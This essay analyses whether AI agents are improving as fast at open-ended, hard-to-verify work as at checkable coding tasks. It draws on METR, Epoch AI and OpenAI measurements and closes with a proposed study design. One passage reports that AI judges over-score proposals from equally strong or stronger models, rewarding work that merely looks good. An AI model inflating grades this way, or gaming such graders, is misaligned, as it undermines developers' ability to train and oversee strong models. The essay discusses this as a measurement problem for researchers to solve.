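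Reports of the result seem to contradict each other. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also states that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Most likely, these are two different standards, and a proposal can be competent without being worth using. According to Antipov, METR found no proposal informative enough to include in its report, and the best models are now close to an acceptable level. The models have improved noticeably within a year at a task that is hard to reward, which is some evidence that training on checkable tasks carries over, but two verbal grades cannot show whether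 they improved as fast as they did at coding.

In another test, models scored critiques of philosophical arguments, and METR compared their scores with those of experts. The best models did better than METR's estimate for experts who had five minutes to think, but no public model matched experts who had 15 minutes. These times are on a different scale from the 27 hours. An expert's tenth hour with an argument may add little to the first, so a model that overtakes the 15-minute experts might have little room left to improve.

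METR also had models grade the proposed evaluations. Their scores agreed fairly well with the researchers' when the proposal came from a model weaker than the judge, but were too high when it came from one that was as strong or stronger. Claude Opus 5.5 scored some of GPT-6 Astra's proposals 0.2 higher than a human expert did, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a problem for developers who hope that graders will improve along with agents, because a company training its strongest model has no stronger judge. Overly generous grading will harm training if it raises the scores of attempts that merely look good more than those of other attempts.

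A similar contrast had appeared in June, when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

Fast feedback may explain part of this contrast. Antipov reports that models outperformed the participating specialists in some of METR's long experiments on optimising machine learning. An agent running such experiments soon finds out whether its last choice was good, and can correct course. It gets no such feedback when it scores a philosophical critique or designs an evaluation for METR. Models may therefore have become good at judgments they can test as they go, while remaining weaker at those they can't. Choosing a six-month research programme involves both kinds of judgment.

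### Faster progress on benchmarks

If carry-over were strong, faster progress on checkable work should have brought faster progress elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and testing how well they predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of them: Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, METR's time horizon and a combined score on maths benchmarks. Two separate straight lines fitted these best, with models that reason at length before answering improving two to three times as fast as other models. (For the time horizon, a straight line means a constant doubling time.)

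Epoch AI warns that these three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers and where developers have focused their training. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up at all.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration even though a program can score it. Models must write working machine learning code in at most five attempts, without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting. If that is right, the extra gains from training did not carry over even to a similar checkable task. The result is weak evidence, though, because it includes only about a year of data on models from before the change, which may be too little to detect a moderate acceleration.

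Research inside AI companies offers another test because it mixes checkable and uncheckable work. If poor judgment were holding agents back, they might speed up coding without speeding up research as a whole. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to this summary, METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up, with some uncertainty, to AI's help with the research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

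These findings are evidence against a severe limit, but human researchers may be supplying the judgment that the models lack. Progress on Epoch AI's index, which Mowshowitz cites for the doubling, also comes mostly from checkable benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR said much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether Anthropic's progress has been uniform.

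### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers tasks that its staff gave to agents in the ordinary course of research. Agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In March the figure was 23%. A task counts as finished only if no one intervened.

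Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to produce output). A program can test inference code for correctness and speed, so this difference is not one between checkable and uncheckable work. The inference code may be more difficult, or may depend on knowledge of OpenAI's systems that an agent lacks.

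METR also found that, among its own tasks of about the length of GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third and failed every time on another third. So an average success rate can hide large differences between tasks that take people equally long.

OpenAI announced in an earlier post in the same series, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A system can meet this definition and still need help with half of its three-hour tasks, if many of those tasks are not well defined.

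### Whether horizons are much shorter in real use

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. He compares agents' horizons, meaning the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, the horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. When he uses an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, the ratios are 133 and 177, which would make the horizons in real use about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

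Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. He thinks part of the gap arises because benchmark designers favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. If he is right about both the gap and the growth, agents are improving faster at checkable work than at other work.

However, his two kinds of horizon define success differently. On a benchmark, an agent succeeds if its result passes a check. At OpenAI it has to finish without intervention, and a person may intervene after a change of mind, or because the agent lacks a password or the task turns out to be impossible. The 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to such cases. If a share $q$ of tasks ends this way whatever their length, the chance of finishing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

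$$P(t) = \frac{1-q}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon on a benchmark and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent's benchmark horizon is 6.6 hours at 80% success, which is 33 times 12 minutes, and five times as long at 50%. That gives $h = 33$ hours and $\beta \approx 0.86$, and the following results:

| Tasks interrupted for unrelated reasons | Success needed on the rest | 80% horizon in real use |
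|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 6.6 hours |
| 10% | 88.9% | 3.0 hours |
| 15% | 94.1% | 1.3 hours |
| 18% | 97.6% | 27 minutes |
| 19% | 98.8% | 12 minutes |
| 20% | 100% | None |

Interruptions in 19% of tasks would be enough to produce the whole 33-fold ratio, even if the agent were exactly as capable at real work as on the benchmark. Interrupting another half a percentage point of tasks would more than halve the horizon again, so a very small change in how often people intervened could explain slow growth from June to October.

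Interruptions of this sort can't explain everything. With the same 19%, the agent would finish about 72% of three-hour tasks, far more than the 46% OpenAI reports for tasks of two to four hours. That 46% suggests the 50% horizon in real use is between two and three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, though this gap is much smaller than the one at 80%.

Differences in human times may explain part of the remaining gap. METR mostly times people who are new to a task, and says they probably take longer than someone who does such work every day. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, and a newcomer would need three times as long, then a three-hour task at OpenAI would be comparable to a nine-hour task at METR. The tenfold gap would shrink to between three- and fourfold.

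Researchers also delegate different tasks as agents improve. Suppose they delegate 100 easy tasks in March and agents finish 80 of them. By October agents finish 90% of easy tasks, and their success on hard tasks has risen from 20% to 40%, so researchers delegate 100 of each. The overall success rate falls from 80% to 65%, although agents have improved at both. The overall rate can also overstate improvement if researchers learn which tasks agents do well and stop delegating the others. This could explain some of the rise from 23% to 46%.

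Ratios between horizons are also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results from 26 models on 228 tasks and finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. If this is also true of the work at OpenAI and Google, a small change in ability or in the mix of tasks could greatly change horizons of 9 and 12 minutes.

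Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how long an agent can work unaided at a real company, and Newsroom America notes that OpenAI reports worse results on its employees' tasks than on METR's. His evidence that agents are improving more slowly at real work is weaker. On the curve in the example, a rise from 23% to 46% on three-hour tasks means that the horizon has grown by a factor of about 3.4, or 4.0 if people interrupt 19% of tasks. METR's doubling time implies growth by a factor of about 3.9 in seven months. The OpenAI figures are therefore consistent with a shorter horizon that grows at about the same pace, provided the mix of tasks did not change much. Because they include plenty of checkable work, we cannot tell from them how fast agents are improving at work that cannot be checked.

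### Why uncheckable work might improve more slowly

If uncheckable work does improve more slowly, there are at least three possible reasons, and each calls for a different response from developers.

Those who expect a limit would argue that agents get few reliable rewards for choosing research questions or weighing arguments, so they learn these skills mainly as a by-product of other training. If this is right, developers need better graders for long work, or many more hours of expert review.

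Weak measurement could produce the same appearance without any real difference in progress. Suppose agents go from doing 20% of open-ended tasks well to doing 60% well, and the people who assess them are right 80% of the time. The assessors would pass

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$$

of the work at first and

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56\%$$

later. An improvement of 40 percentage points would look like one of 24. Small samples add to the problem, as with METR's data on maintainers, which could not show whether merge rates were keeping pace with test scores. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

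The third possibility is that agents lack context. A researcher who delegates a task may leave out what every colleague knows, such as which dataset has errors or why the team abandoned an approach. A skilled newcomer given the same brief would also do badly. Open-ended work may depend on this knowledge more than well-specified benchmark tasks do. If so, better access to a project's records could help agents more than any change in training.

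To separate these explanations, a study would have to vary training, grading and context independently. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by two METR researchers, avoids the changing mix of tasks in OpenAI's data by giving everyone the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 for eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A much smaller speed-up between the same two models on an open-ended task would be evidence of slower progress on such work, though it would not reveal the cause.

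To find the cause, a developer could make three copies of one model. It would train one further on checkable tasks and another on open-ended tasks with expert grades, using the same amount of computing power for both, and leave the third unchanged. All three would then do the same new open-ended tasks, such as planning a programme of battery experiments, once with only a short brief and once with the project's full records. Experts who did not know which copy had done the work would grade it twice, first in an hour and then over several days. The explanations predict different results:

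| Main cause of slower progress | Training on expert grades | Giving agents the full records | Grading more carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak training signal | Work improves a lot | Little effect | Little effect |
| Weak measurement | Little extra improvement | Little effect | Hidden progress appears |
| Missing context | Little extra improvement | Work improves a lot | Little effect |

The study would also measure carry-over directly. If the copy trained on checkable tasks did much better than the unchanged copy, and almost as well as the copy trained on expert grades, developers would need few rewards for long work. If it did no better than the unchanged copy, they would need many.

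The final grading would be affordable. Fifty month-long tasks, three copies and two levels of context make 300 pieces of work. At the rates used earlier, 43 hours of careful review per piece and $127.50 an hour, having one expert grade every piece would cost about $1.6 million, and having three would cost about $4.9 million. Training on expert grades would cost more, since a single pass through 100 month-long tasks costs $4.4 million at the same rates. The study would also need a leading developer's cooperation, because outsiders can't retrain its models.
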